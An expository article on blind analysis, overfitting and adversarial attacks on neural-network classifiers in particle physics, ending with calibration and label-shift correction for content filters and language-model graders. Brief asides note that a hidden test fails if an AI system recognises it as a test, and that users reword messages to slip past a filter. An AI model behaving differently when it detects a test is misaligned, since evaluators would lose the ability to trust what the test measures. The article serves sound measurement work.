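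LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) looks for dark matter with a tank of liquid xenon nearly a mile underground in South Dakota. A particle that hits a xenon nucleus produces a flash of light and frees some electrons, which drift to the top of the liquid and cause a second flash. *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering* (Akerib, Al Musalhi et al., 2025) describes how LZ made its fake events. The team combined first flashes from one set of real calibration events with second flashes from another, and had kept both sets from the analysts. Some fakes imitated heavy dark matter, and others imitated neutrinos from the Sun, whose signals look almost the same as those of light dark matter.

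The analysts knew only that there was a 90% chance that between zero and three fakes would survive their cuts. After finalising the analysis, they learned that the region they were searching had contained one fake, which had passed the cuts. So few fakes could do little to hide the total number of real events. They mainly kept the analysts from being sure whether any particular event was real, which made it risky to design a cut around one. The analysts' fit to 19 events found no sign of dark matter but did find solar neutrinos, with a significance of 4.5 standard deviations.

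An experiment can hide the total number of real events by using more salt, which is fake events mixed into the data. In the search described in *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018), physicists replaced 393 real events with fake ones. After the cuts, 105 fake events and 401 real ones remained in the signal region.

Salting works only if the fake events are believable, and *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) notes that this can be difficult to achieve. Analysts who can recognise the fakes are no longer blind. Similarly, a hidden test of an AI system fails if the system recognises it as a test.

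### Unblinding, and mistakes found afterwards

Before unblinding, analysts fix the cuts, the classifier and its thresholds, the background prediction, the uncertainties and the statistical method. They test all of these on control and validation regions and write them up for colleagues to review. Klein and Roodman note that a collaboration can require these colleagues to approve the unblinding. The analysts then apply the fixed method to the hidden data.

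Sometimes analysts find a mistake only after unblinding, such as a forgotten cut that left obvious background events in the signal region. Klein and Roodman don't think blinding obliges anyone to publish a number they know is wrong. The analysts can keep the events and accept a weaker result, or they can add the missing cut, state that they added it after unblinding, and assess how this affects the statistics. Ideally, they decide in advance which they would do. But they may not adjust the cuts to remove or keep individual events.

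LUX, LZ's predecessor, faced such a case. *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (2016) reports that, after removing the salt, physicists found two groups of events in which unrelated flashes had coincided by chance. They added two cuts to remove these events and disclosed that they had done so after unblinding. They tuned the cuts only on calibration data, which limited their freedom to target particular events, although they had already seen the events that prompted the cuts. *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019), a thesis on both experiments, explains that salting had allowed LUX analysts to use all the data from the start. They still did not identify these two groups until they had removed the salt.

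Another option is to publish both versions of the result. In 1985, physicists in Irvine, California, tested Newton's law of gravity without knowing the exact mass of one of their test objects. They later improved the analysis, but also published the result from before the improvements.

### Tuning a classifier on the answer

Machine learning gives analysts many more choices, including a network's architecture, its threshold and when to stop training. Suppose there is no signal and they train 20 networks, each of which selects 100 background events on average. Each count fluctuates by about 10. If the networks select largely different events, the highest of the 20 counts will be about 119 on average. Analysts who report only the network with the highest count would have an excess of 1.9 standard errors. Real networks usually select many of the same events, which makes the effect smaller, but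 analysts can easily try hundreds.

Automating the choice of cuts doesn't remove the problem. LZ refined some of its cuts with an algorithm that adjusted several at once to improve the ratio of signal to background. If analysts ran such an algorithm on the real events in the signal region, it could fit the cuts to chance fluctuations much more efficiently than a person could. Similarly, analysts can safely stop training a network when it no longer improves on separate simulated events, but not when it gives the largest excess in the real data.

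Analysts make a related error when they test a network on its own training examples, whose labels it may have memorised. Suppose GN2 accepted 73% of the simulated b-jets it trained on but only 70% of new ones. Analysts who measured its efficiency on the training jets would predict too much signal. This could easily happen, because ATLAS analyses may use the same simulated samples that GN2 was trained on.

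This is why the ATLAS Collaboration trains four copies of GN2, a method called four-fold training. A pseudo-random number, calculated from the event's number and some properties of the jet, assigns each simulated jet to one of four groups. Each copy trains on three of the groups and scores the jets in the remaining one, so every simulated jet can be used for both training and predictions. The four networks perform equally well within statistical errors. The method protects against memorised jets, but not against a flaw in the simulation that affects all four groups.

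### Training on the data being searched

In some searches, physicists do not know what the signal looks like, so they cannot simulate it. They can instead train a classifier on the real, unlabelled collisions they are searching, a method called weak supervision. They choose a narrow window of mass and train a network to distinguish events inside it from events in the sidebands on either side.

This can work even though nobody knows which events are signal. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the fractions of signal in the window and the sidebands, and let $\lambda(x)$ again be the likelihood ratio of signal to background. If background events look the same in both places, an ideal network learns

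$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{window})}{p(x\mid\text{sidebands})} = \frac{f_1\,\lambda(x) + 1 - f_1}{f_2\,\lambda(x) + 1 - f_2}$$

As long as $f_1$ is larger than $f_2$, this ratio increases with $\lambda$, so the network ranks events in the best possible order. If the window contains 1% signal and the sidebands contain none, events that are 100 times as common in signal as in background have a ratio of about 2.

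If there is no signal, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the network can learn only chance differences. Suppose the background events in the window fall into 100 types, with 100 events of each type expected. The counts fluctuate by about 10, so the ten types with the highest counts will have an average of about 17 extra events each. A network that learns to pick those ten types will select about 1,170 events where the analysts expect 1,000, an excess of more than five standard errors with no signal present.

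Physicists avoid this by splitting the data into, say, five parts. They train a network on four parts, use it to select events from the fifth, repeat this until they have selected events from every part, and add up the selected events. The fluctuations in the four training parts are independent of those in the fifth, so a network that has learned the training fluctuations still selects the expected number of events from the fifth on average. A real signal is present in all five parts, so a network trained on four of them can still find it in the fifth. Physicists must decide beforehand what fraction of events to keep, and must use only the four training parts to decide when to stop training.

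Splitting the data doesn't help if background events in the window differ from those in the sidebands, perhaps because an input depends on mass. All five networks can then learn the same difference and produce the same false peak.

### Counting the places searched

When physicists don't know a particle's mass, they search many windows, and a large fluctuation in one of them becomes more likely. If the probability of a chance excess is $p$ in each of $N$ independent places, the probability of at least one such excess is

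$$p_{\text{global}} = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

which is roughly $Np$ when $Np$ is small. Physicists call $p$ the local probability, and describe its equivalent in standard deviations as the local significance.

In September 2026, LZ reported a single event that known backgrounds could hardly explain. *Boosted dark particles and the LZ nuclear recoil event* (2026) puts the expected background near the event's energy at 0.011 events. *Dark Matter at the Kinematic Edge* (2026) gives a maximum local significance of 3.4 standard deviations, a probability of about 0.00034. If this were the largest excess in ten independent places, the global probability would be 0.0034, or 2.7 standard deviations. With 100 places, it would be 0.033, or 1.8 standard deviations.

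LZ's case is less simple, because several types of dark-matter interaction could explain the same event. The tests for these types are not independent, so multiplying the p-value by the number of tests would overcorrect. SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) calls the event the experiment's most compelling hint so far, but says it does not meet the threshold for a discovery.

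When the places they search overlap, physicists can simulate the entire search many times on data with no signal and count how often the largest excess anywhere is at least as large as the one they found. In a weakly supervised search, they have to retrain the networks each time, since training is part of the search. They also have to include every threshold they tried, which is easier if they listed the thresholds before looking at the data.

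### What blinding can't do, and what it costs

Klein and Roodman stress that blinding guards only against the experimenters' influence on the result. If the simulation and the method share an error, blind analysts will still get the wrong answer. All five muon teams, for example, used data from the same 24 detectors, so their secret offsets could not have protected them from a fault in those detectors.

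Blinding can also delay the discovery of mistakes, because some checks are possible only after unblinding. Symmetry's *the facts and nothing but the facts* reports other complaints: blind analyses are harder to design and take longer, and some scientists feel they waste time studying fake data. Klein and Roodman reply that analysts should hide as little as possible, so most checks can proceed as usual. In the examples they studied, blinding slowed the work only because people checked it more carefully before unblinding.

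They take more seriously the objection that analysts may miss something unexpected. They quote a physicist whose team was searching for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had wrongly limited the decay to fewer than about one pion in a million, so the team concentrated on reducing the background. Then an experiment at CERN found that about one pion in 10,000 decays this way. The physicist looked at the right part of the team's own data and found an obvious signal that "could have been seen on the first day."

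Analysts can guard against this by openly examining a small random sample of the data. LIGO, which looks for gravitational waves, tuned one of its searches on 10% of its data and then left that part out of the final result. An open sample would have revealed the pion signal, but a rare detector fault might not appear in it.

MacCoun reports that researchers in Perlmutter's group felt that blinding made them more creative. This is only their impression, and MacCoun wants scientists to test blinding as they would any other treatment, measuring its drawbacks as well as its benefits.

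## Simulation errors that pass the standard checks

An inaccurate simulation can mislead physicists even in a blind analysis, and the usual comparisons with real collisions may not reveal the problem. These comparisons cover only one or two inputs at a time, but a network with 200 inputs can use any combination of them, including 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three.

Physicists themselves have made this criticism. In 2019 Nachman and Shimmin borrowed the adversarial attack from AI safety research, a small change to a network's inputs designed to make the network fail. They used it to test how badly an undetected simulation error could mislead an analysis.

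### The worst small error

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input $x$ by a small step $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the network's error:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $J$ is the training loss, and the sign of its gradient gives the harmful direction for each input. Suppose a network has 200 inputs, and one step in any of them changes its score by 0.01. The score changes by 2 if all the steps push it the same way, but typically by only $0.01 \times \sqrt{200} \approx 0.14$ if the steps go in random directions, because they mostly cancel. An attack can therefore reverse a decision with shifts too small to notice in any single input, and it becomes more effective as the number of inputs grows.

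Nachman and Shimmin attacked the two networks they had compared on simulated jets. Both networks were trained to separate signal jets, which come from Z bosons, from ordinary jets. The low-level network took up to 64 particles per jet as input and had an AUC of 0.88. The high-level network took four summary quantities, including the jet's mass, and had an AUC of 0.79. Changing the momentum of particles in signal jets by at most 1%, and their angles by similarly small amounts, lowered the expected significance by about 30% for both networks.

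That attack was artificial because it changed only the signal and did not account for the quantities that physicists would check. Nachman and Shimmin built a more realistic attack by training another network to alter all jets, signal and background, by a single rule, as a faulty detector model might. The network had to make signal jets look like background to the classifier while leaving the mass, momentum and classifier score of background jets almost unchanged.

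They then treated the altered jets as real data and compared them with the original simulation in a control region. The histograms of score, momentum and mass all agreed, with chi-squared values of 14.7 for 14 degrees of freedom, 25.0 for 40 and 37.8 for 40, so analysts would have had no reason to suspect a problem. But at the threshold they would have chosen, the low-level network's true significance was about 25% lower than expected, so a search designed to reach 5 standard deviations would have reached about 3.75.

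The high-level network's significance was off by only about 15%, because it relied heavily on the jet's mass, which the attack could barely change. The low-level network would still have been the better choice, because its significance factor would have fallen from 2.5 to about 1.9, while the high-level network's was only 1.5 even before the attack.

Nachman and Shimmin also stopped training some low-level networks early. A network stopped when it matched the high-level network's performance was almost immune to the attack, and further training tended to make it more vulnerable. They suspect that the extra information a low-level network learns late in training is more sensitive to small shifts. The pattern had exceptions that depended on the random starting point, so early stopping is a promising but not dependable way to make a network more robust.

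A stronger attack might have caused a larger error. This one couldn't split a particle in two or add new ones, although such details are especially hard to simulate accurately. Nachman and Shimmin therefore call their result a "lower bound for the upper bound", meaning that the worst possible error is at least this large, but nobody knows how much larger.

### Preserving the histograms and correlations

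In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) describe CONSERVAttack, an attack designed to pass the checks that physicists usually make. It is meant to change a network's decisions while preserving the histogram of each input and the linear correlation between each pair of inputs. It sets no limit on how far a single event may move. For example, if one event's momentum changes from 40 to 90 GeV and another's from 90 to 40 GeV, the momentum histogram stays the same.

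The attack tries several changes to each input in the direction that increases the network's error. It picks the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of the change in the histograms and the change in the correlations. The second part is

$$\Delta_F = \frac{\lVert C_{\text{altered}} - C_{\text{original}} \rVert}{\lVert C_{\text{original}} \rVert}$$

where $C$ is the table of correlations between inputs and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The attack repeats this ten times, normally leaving an event alone once its label has changed.

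The fooling ratio is the fraction of events whose label changes. It averaged 89% over ten training runs for a network with 30 inputs that identified Higgs bosons. It was 67.5% for a network with 87 inputs that distinguished between jets from top-quark pairs and jets from W boson pairs. The histograms barely changed, though $\Delta_F$ reached nearly 0.2. Bechtle and colleagues judged the agreement by eye, without a threshold for statistical significance, so a large enough sample of real data might still reveal the changes.

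An attack is harder to hide when there are fewer inputs. In a made-up example with two inputs, signal events clustered at the centre of a plane and background events formed a ring around them. The attack moved many background events from the ring into the centre, but it changed only 35% of the labels and visibly distorted the histograms.

Bechtle and colleagues tested two defences on the Higgs network. They used attacks built for copies of the network trained from other random starting points, reasoning that a simulation error wouldn't be tailored to one particular network. These attacks had a fooling ratio of about 70%. Adding attacked events to the training data reduced it to about 20% on average, or 15% for the best version from each run. The second defence was a separate network trained to detect altered events. After the physicists removed the events it flagged, the fooling ratio was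 5–8%.

The detector could recognise the altered events, so a two-sample test might well expose such an error even though the histograms and correlations do not. Bechtle and colleagues also tried a stricter attack that had to preserve non-linear relations between pairs of inputs. It changed fewer labels than an ordinary attack on the same small sample, and a detector recognised the altered events from both attacks about equally well.

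### Staying within the detector's uncertainties

Physicists know roughly how accurately their detectors measure momentum and angle, which rules out many of the changes CONSERVAttack can make. *MiniFool* (2025) introduced an attack that accounts for these uncertainties. It also found that the size of the uncertainty needed to change a label helps separate correct classifications from wrong ones. But its attack could shift a whole sample in the same direction, which visibly distorted the histograms.

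Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, required shifts that look more like ordinary measurement errors. Their attack maximises

$$L_{\text{attack}} = L_{\text{classification}} - \lambda_1\,\chi^2 - \lambda_2 \left\langle \left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 \right\rangle$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the shift in input $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is its assumed uncertainty. In the first two tasks below, this uncertainty was 2% for momenta and 0.1% for angles. The $\chi^2$ term penalises changes to the histograms, and the last term keeps the shifts small and centred on zero. No input could move by more than three standard deviations.

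With these limits, the attack changed only 2–3% of decisions. The table compares three networks to simple cuts on a few quantities. The last two columns give the fraction of signal kept before and after the attack, with each network's threshold set to reject as much background as the cuts did.

| Task | Network parameters | Network's AUC | Signal kept by network | Signal kept by cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
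| Top-quark pairs or W pairs | 7,000 | 0.842 → 0.815 | 60.0% → 58.0% | 39.4% → 39.4% |
| Quark or gluon jets | 100,000 | 0.704 → 0.692 | 79.4% → 78.1% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Missing momentum above or below 60 GeV | 400,000 | 0.668 → 0.658 | 49.0% → 48.0% | 40.5% → 40.1% |

The shifts barely affected the cuts, but Flek and colleagues had designed the shifts to mislead the networks. One cut required a jet momentum above 60 GeV, and an attack aimed at it could have made jets fail by lowering their momentum from 61 to 59 GeV. Even with the shifts, each network kept considerably more signal than the cuts did.

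The smallest network lost the most, whereas Nachman and Shimmin had found the network with more inputs to be more vulnerable. Flek and colleagues suggest that the small network depended on a few important inputs, while the larger ones based their decisions on many tracks. That is plausible, but the three networks also had different tasks and inputs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

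For the first task, Flek and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish original signal events from altered ones. Its AUC was 0.495, no better than guessing. The change is still detectable in principle. The first network's AUC depends only on how its scores are distributed for signal and for background, so a change in its AUC means at least one of those distributions changed. Physicists could look for this by plotting the scores in a sample of known composition. For example, if the fraction of signal above a fixed threshold fell from 60% to 58%, the drop would be about four standard errors in a pure sample of 10,000 signal events.

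### What 89% and 2–3% mean

Both studies included a task with top-quark and W boson pairs, yet the fooling ratio was 67.5% for CONSERVAttack and 2–3% for Flek and colleagues. The inputs and networks differed, but the main reason is probably how far each attack could move a single event. CONSERVAttack could move an event a long way if changes to other events compensated. Flek and colleagues allowed only small shifts, and most of the events that crossed the threshold were already close to it.

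The 89% figure shows that physicists who know only that a simulation's histograms and linear correlations look right cannot rule out an error that changes most of the network's decisions. The 2–3% figure applies if the only errors are detector effects of the assumed size, so it leaves out errors in the theory, such as a wrong model of how quarks turn into particles. Neither figure is a strict maximum, because a better attack might change more decisions, and neither estimates the error in any real simulation.

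A small fooling ratio can still mean a large error in a mis-tag rate. If a tagger accepts 1% of light-jets in simulation and 1.4% in reality, it behaves differently for only 0.4% of light-jets, but the real mis-tag rate is 1.4 times the simulated one, so the simulated background is much too low. GN2's measured scale factors for light-jets are mostly 1.3–1.5, which correspond to errors of about this relative size.

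Flek and colleagues propose using their attack to estimate an uncertainty. Physicists would first use known detector uncertainties to limit how much each input can change. They would then generate the altered events and check that the histograms and correlations still agree and that a second network can't detect the difference. They would take the change in the classifier's performance as the estimate. In the first task, the fraction of signal kept fell from 60% to 58%, a relative uncertainty of about 3%. Flek and colleagues stress that this estimate describes what the assumed uncertainties allow and doesn't imply that nature contains such a bias.

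Bechtle and colleagues would add an uncertainty only as a last resort. They see no need for one if the fooling ratio is within the known physical uncertainties after the detector has removed suspicious events, and if the detector flags the same fraction of real and simulated events. Otherwise, they think physicists should first look for a missing physical cause. The first condition is hard to apply literally, because a fooling ratio is a fraction of changed labels, while most physical uncertainties describe changes in an event count. For example, if three events enter a selection and three leave it, six labels change but the count stays the same.

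### Nature does not aim at the network

Nachman and Shimmin compare their attacker to a demon that intervenes between a collision and its measurement, and they acknowledge that no such demon exists. A simulation error comes from something like a misplaced detector layer, and nothing makes it push every input in the direction that most harms a particular network. In the example with 200 inputs, unrelated errors would typically change the score by 0.14 instead of 2. But one cause can shift many inputs together, so a real error could do more damage than unrelated errors would.

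Bechtle and colleagues looked for signs of such errors in real collisions that CMS recorded in 2012. They had trained their detector network only on simulated events, some altered by the attack. At strict thresholds, the network accepted about 80% of unaltered simulated events and nearly the same fraction of real ones. If real collisions differed from simulation in the way the altered events do, the network should have flagged more of them. This is some evidence against that kind of error, though the results varied more between training runs for real events than for simulated ones.

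Calibration is a stronger defence because it works even if the error is large. In *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022) attacked a b-jet tagger that takes 184 inputs. They kept the changes to the histograms they examined within the 10–20% by which simulation and data typically disagree. At a mis-tag rate of 1%, the attack reduced the tagger's efficiency from 73% to 60%. If real b-jets differed from simulated ones in this way, physicists would measure a scale factor of 60/73 ≈ 0.82 and use it to correct their predictions. They would not need to know which combination of inputs had caused the problem.

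As with any scale factor, this works only if the error has the same effect in the calibration sample as in the events the physicists want to study. They have no real sample of the signal from a hypothetical particle. An error like the one Nachman and Shimmin constructed would leave the background looking right and make the signal harder to recognise, and no control region would reveal it.

Suppose a search expects no background and finds no events. Physicists exclude a theory at 95% confidence if it had less than a 5% chance of producing this result. If a theory predicts 3.6 events after the selection, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-3.6} \approx 2.7\%$, so they exclude it. But if the selection's true efficiency is 25% lower than in the simulation, the theory predicts only 2.7 events. The chance of seeing none is then 6.7%, and they should not have excluded the theory.

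The danger is smaller if the hypothetical particle decays into familiar objects. For instance, physicists can apply measured scale factors to b-jets, whatever produced them. They have no such measurement for a network that classifies whole events by the pattern of a new particle's decay, or for one used to search for jets unlike any that known particles produce. They can test such a network on similar known processes, but must still assume that the simulation is equally accurate for the new process.

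An error could also affect the background only in the signal region. In another version of their attack, Bechtle and colleagues split the simulated Higgs sample at a value of its most useful mass variable. They limited how much the histograms and correlations could change below the split and allowed large, unrestricted changes above it. The attack changed nearly all of the network's decisions above the split and nearly 80% overall. Unrestricted changes can be expected to fool a network, but the control region below the split would still have looked normal.

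### Training on distorted jets

Physicists can also try to make a tagger less sensitive to simulation errors, as well as measuring its errors. Stein and colleagues trained a second version of their tagger entirely on attacked jets, recalculating the attack as the network changed. Before any attack, the two versions performed almost equally well, with the same AUC of 0.946 for separating b-jets from light-jets. When each version was attacked separately, performance in separating c-jets from light-jets fell by about 21% for the ordinary version and by 8.2% for the version trained on attacked jets.

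The attacks also shifted track displacements differently for the two versions of the tagger. Tracks in b-jets tend to have positive displacements, while those in light-jets are spread roughly evenly around zero. Against the ordinary tagger, a strong attack gave light-jets more positive displacements and b-jets more negative ones, reversing the pattern the tagger had learned. Against the adversarially trained tagger, it moved displacements in both directions about equally. Stein and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training had made the loss nearly flat around each jet, so no direction was particularly harmful.

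Resistance to an attack doesn't guarantee better performance on real jets. Stein (2023), in *A modern framework for jet tagger development*, tested whether adversarial training helps on real jets, using a transformer tagger and 2017 CMS data. In a sample rich in light jets, the tagger's scores on simulated jets matched its scores on real ones much better after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The comparison covered only one kind of sample and included only statistical uncertainties, but it tested the tagger against simulation errors that nobody had designed. The *HHH Whitepaper* (2024) reports a similar improvement for DeepJet, an older CMS tagger, with little change in performance.

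CMS has since used adversarial training for UParT, a transformer that identifies b-jets, c-jets and tau leptons and is the first CMS tagger to try to identify jets from strange quarks. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by the same step, but the method in Sarkar (2024) accounts for how strongly each input affects the loss. Sarkar's method is meant to reduce differences between data and simulation before calibration. *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (2026) describes UParT as the best-performing CMS tagger for b-jets and c-jets, and Seidel reports that CMS has commissioned it on recent data.

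Robustness training would be risky if physicists used it as a reason to reduce their uncertainties without measuring the tagger again. Ghosh and Nachman found that training a network to ignore the difference between two generators reduced the apparent error but not the real one. Flek and colleagues retrained their first network on a mixture of original and altered events, and it did about equally well on both, with AUCs of 0.840 and 0.846. But they had designed the altered events to fool the network before it was retrained, so the result doesn't show how the retrained network would handle a new attack.

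### Flagging unfamiliar events

An ordinary classifier cannot indicate that an event resembles nothing in its training data. Its class probabilities must add up to one, so even a very strange event can receive a confident label. *Probabilistic Energy-Based Neural Networks for Uncertainty-Aware Collider Data Analyses* (Ramos, Hammad and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that also measures how closely an event resembles its training data.

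The network turns each event into a point in an abstract space that contains one reference point for signal and another for background. The "energy" $E_y$, which has nothing to do with the energy of the collision, is the squared distance from the event to the reference point of class $y$. The probability of each class and the familiarity score are then

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{-E_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-E_{y'}(x)}}, \qquad S(x) = \min_y E_y(x)$$

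An event with energies of 0.1 for signal and 4 for background has a 98% probability of being signal. An event with energies of 100 for signal and 110 for background has a probability above 99.99%, although it is far from both reference points. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the energies, but $S$ is 0.1 for the first event and 100 for the second. Physicists can set a threshold on $S$ that only a small share of familiar events exceed, such as 1%, and flag every event above it.

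Ramos and colleagues tested the flagging on made-up data with 20 inputs, two well-separated classes and broadly scattered noise that the network had not seen in training. The flagging correctly sorted 97.1% of events into familiar and noise. The test was easy because most of the noise lay far from both classes.

They did not test flagging in their collider example, which used simulated Higgs bosons decaying to tau leptons. There they adjusted how sharply the energies translate into probabilities, so that the signal histogram would change less when the tau energy scale shifted. This constrained the signal strength slightly better than an earlier uncertainty-aware network did.

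A familiarity score describes one event at a time, so it may miss the errors that the attacks imitate. If a simulation produces the right kinds of events in the wrong proportions, every real event looks familiar even though the predicted counts are wrong. Physicists also can't simply discard the events that a network flags as unfamiliar, because an unknown particle might produce such events.

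## Applying these methods to AI classifiers whose inputs change

Many AI systems classify inputs, much as a jet tagger does. A content filter labels messages as harmful or harmless, a medical image reader labels tissue slides as showing cancer or not, and a language model used as a grader labels another model's answers as correct or incorrect. Each is a fixed function that nobody can interpret, and in use it receives inputs unlike those its developers tested it on.

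To calibrate a tagger, physicists need samples of known composition, and error rates that stay the same between those samples and the events they want to study. To use nuisance parameters, they need a list of what might change and by how much. Their statistical errors also assume many independent cases. AI deployments meet these conditions only in part:

| Requirement | Content filter | Medical image reader | Language-model grader |
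|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of known composition | people can label a sample | biopsies or follow-up settle some cases | answer keys for exam questions, human opinion for the rest |
| Stable error rates | doubtful, because users change how they write | doubtful between hospitals | doubtful between the models it grades |
| List of shifts with sizes | none | partial, for scanners and stains | partial, for length and style |
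| Many independent cases | yes, apart from copied messages | limited by the number of patients | limited by the number of questions |

The last row is easy to overlook. Suppose an image classifier labels 90% of 10,000 image tiles correctly. If the tiles are independent, the standard error of its accuracy is 0.3 percentage points. If the tiles come from only 50 patients, and all of a patient's tiles succeed or fail together, the standard error is 4.2 points.

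### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be the input and $y$ its true label. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the probability of each label for a given input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Under *label shift*, the proportions of the classes $p(y)$ change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x\mid y)$, stays the same. Under *concept shift*, the correct label for a given input changes, for example when a harmless phrase becomes a slur.

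*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical model trained in August to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have it. In January the model flags 5% of patients. Without new diagnoses, the clinic has to guess what changed.

A cruder classifier might diagnose pneumonia in everyone who coughs. If 10% of patients had pneumonia in August, and 80% of them coughed, as did 20% of the others, the classifier was right 80% of the time. In January, half of all patients cough. Under label shift, patients with and without pneumonia cough at the same rates as in August, so half of all patients must have pneumonia, and the classifier is still right 80% of the time. Under covariate shift, the chance of pneumonia is the same as in August for patients who cough (31%) and for those who don't (3%), so only 17% of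 all patients have it, and the classifier is right 64% of the time.

The January records look identical in both cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that no one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data without an assumption that fixes $p(y\mid x)$ there, even if they know everything about the old data and the exact distribution of the new inputs. If concept shift is possible and unlimited, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

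Theorists often bound the error on new data by the error on old data plus a measure of the shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) develops this approach. The result still applies, because the measure has to include any change in $p(y\mid x)$, which unlabelled inputs carry no information about.

Some methods estimate accuracy on new data by relying on an assumption instead of labels. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the fraction of old examples below it equals the classifier's error rate on them. If the error rate was 10%, 10% of the old examples fall below the threshold. If 25% of the new examples fall below it, the predicted accuracy is 75%. On image and language benchmarks, their method predicted accuracy two to four times as precisely as earlier methods, but they also prove that it must fail for some shifts in the data.

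*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) describes a search for a simple second classifier that agrees with the first on the old data and contradicts it on the new data. If there is none, the first classifier's error on the new data is probably low, provided that the true labels follow a fairly simple rule. Nobody can check that condition without some labels for the new data.

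### Correcting a filter's count

Suppose a filter flags 8% of the messages on a platform. In tests it caught 90% of harmful messages, its sensitivity, and flagged 5% of harmless ones, its false-positive rate. Physicists would call these its efficiency and its mis-tag rate. If both rates still hold, the true share of harmful messages is

$$\frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}} = \frac{0.08 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} \approx 3.5\%$$

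Lipton and colleagues extended this correction to any number of classes. They used a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each output for each true class. Multiplying this matrix by the true class proportions gives the output proportions, so multiplying the output proportions by its inverse recovers the true ones. The method works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, but it requires label shift, old examples of every class that occurs in the new data, and an invertible matrix. Epidemiologists had used a version of the same estimator since the 1960s.

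ATLAS physicists use this algebra to count false electrons and muons, as *Tools for estimating fake/non-prompt lepton backgrounds with the ATLAS detector* (2022) describes. They sort candidates into "tight" ones, which pass strict criteria, and "loose" ones, which pass only weaker criteria. If $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_f$ are the fractions of real and fake leptons that pass the strict criteria, then

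$$\begin{aligned} N_{\text{tight}} &= \varepsilon_r N_{\text{real}} + \varepsilon_f N_{\text{fake}} \\ N_{\text{loose}} &= (1-\varepsilon_r)\,N_{\text{real}} + (1-\varepsilon_f)\,N_{\text{fake}} \end{aligned}$$

With 800 tight and 9,200 loose candidates and filter rates of 90% and 5%, this gives about 353 real leptons, the same 3.5%. The earlier calculation with quark and gluon jets started from known proportions and solved similar equations for the rates.

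If the filter's false-positive rate in use is 7% rather than 5%, the true share of harmful messages is (0.08 − 0.07)/(0.90 − 0.07), or 1.2%, about a third of the first estimate. The share of flagged messages that are harmful falls from 40% to 14%. The filter flags 8% of messages in both cases, so its output doesn't show which false-positive rate is correct.

Labelling more messages helps only if they come from current traffic. With 1,000 labelled harmless messages, the false-positive rate has a standard error of 0.7 points, which makes the estimate 3.5 ± 0.8%. Labelling 10,000 would reduce the standard error to about 0.25 points, but if they all date from before the rate changed, the estimate will be wrong despite its smaller error bar.

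ATLAS physicists treat the two efficiencies as uncertain. In *Measurement of the cross-section for the production of a W boson* (2026), they measured the fake efficiency in different control regions, repeated the calculation with each value and took the change in the result as an uncertainty. The filter's owner could measure the false-positive rate on several kinds of current traffic. If it ranged from 5% to 7%, the estimated share of harmful messages would be between 1.2% and 3.5%.

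The formula can also give impossible answers, such as an estimate of −1.2% if the filter flagged only 4% of messages. ATLAS has a version that fits the counts by maximum likelihood and doesn't allow negative numbers. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a maximum-likelihood alternative for classifiers. A negative estimate is still a useful warning that the assumed rates may be wrong.

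*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the correction works under label shift because the sensitivity and false-positive rate then stay the same on the new data. Label shift is plausible for pneumonia, since an outbreak changes how many people are ill much more than it changes what the illness looks like on an X-ray. It is less plausible for a filter, because people who want to get past it can reword their messages, which lowers its sensitivity.

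### Adding a small labelled sample

If people can label a random sample of the new cases, they no longer need to assume how the data have shifted. They could use the labelled sample alone, but a large number of automatic judgments can make the estimate more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)$$

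The first term is the average output of the classifier $f$ on $N$ unlabelled cases. The second, called the rectifier, is the average error of $f$ on $n$ labelled cases.

For example, suppose a language model grades 100,000 answers and passes 80% of them. People check 500 others drawn from the same source. The grader passes 82% of these and people pass 74%, so the rectifier is 8 points, and subtracting it from 80% gives an estimate of 72%. If the grader wrongly passes 10% of the 500 and wrongly fails 2%, the 95% interval is ± 3.0 points, compared with ± 3.8 points using only the human labels. Matching the narrower interval with human labels alone would take about 840 of them, which is called the effective sample size.

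A bad grader could make the estimate less precise, so later versions multiply the grader's judgments by a weight $\lambda$ in both terms. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the grader is biased, and that with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as human labels alone. If the grader is useless, the best weight is zero, which leaves only the human labels.

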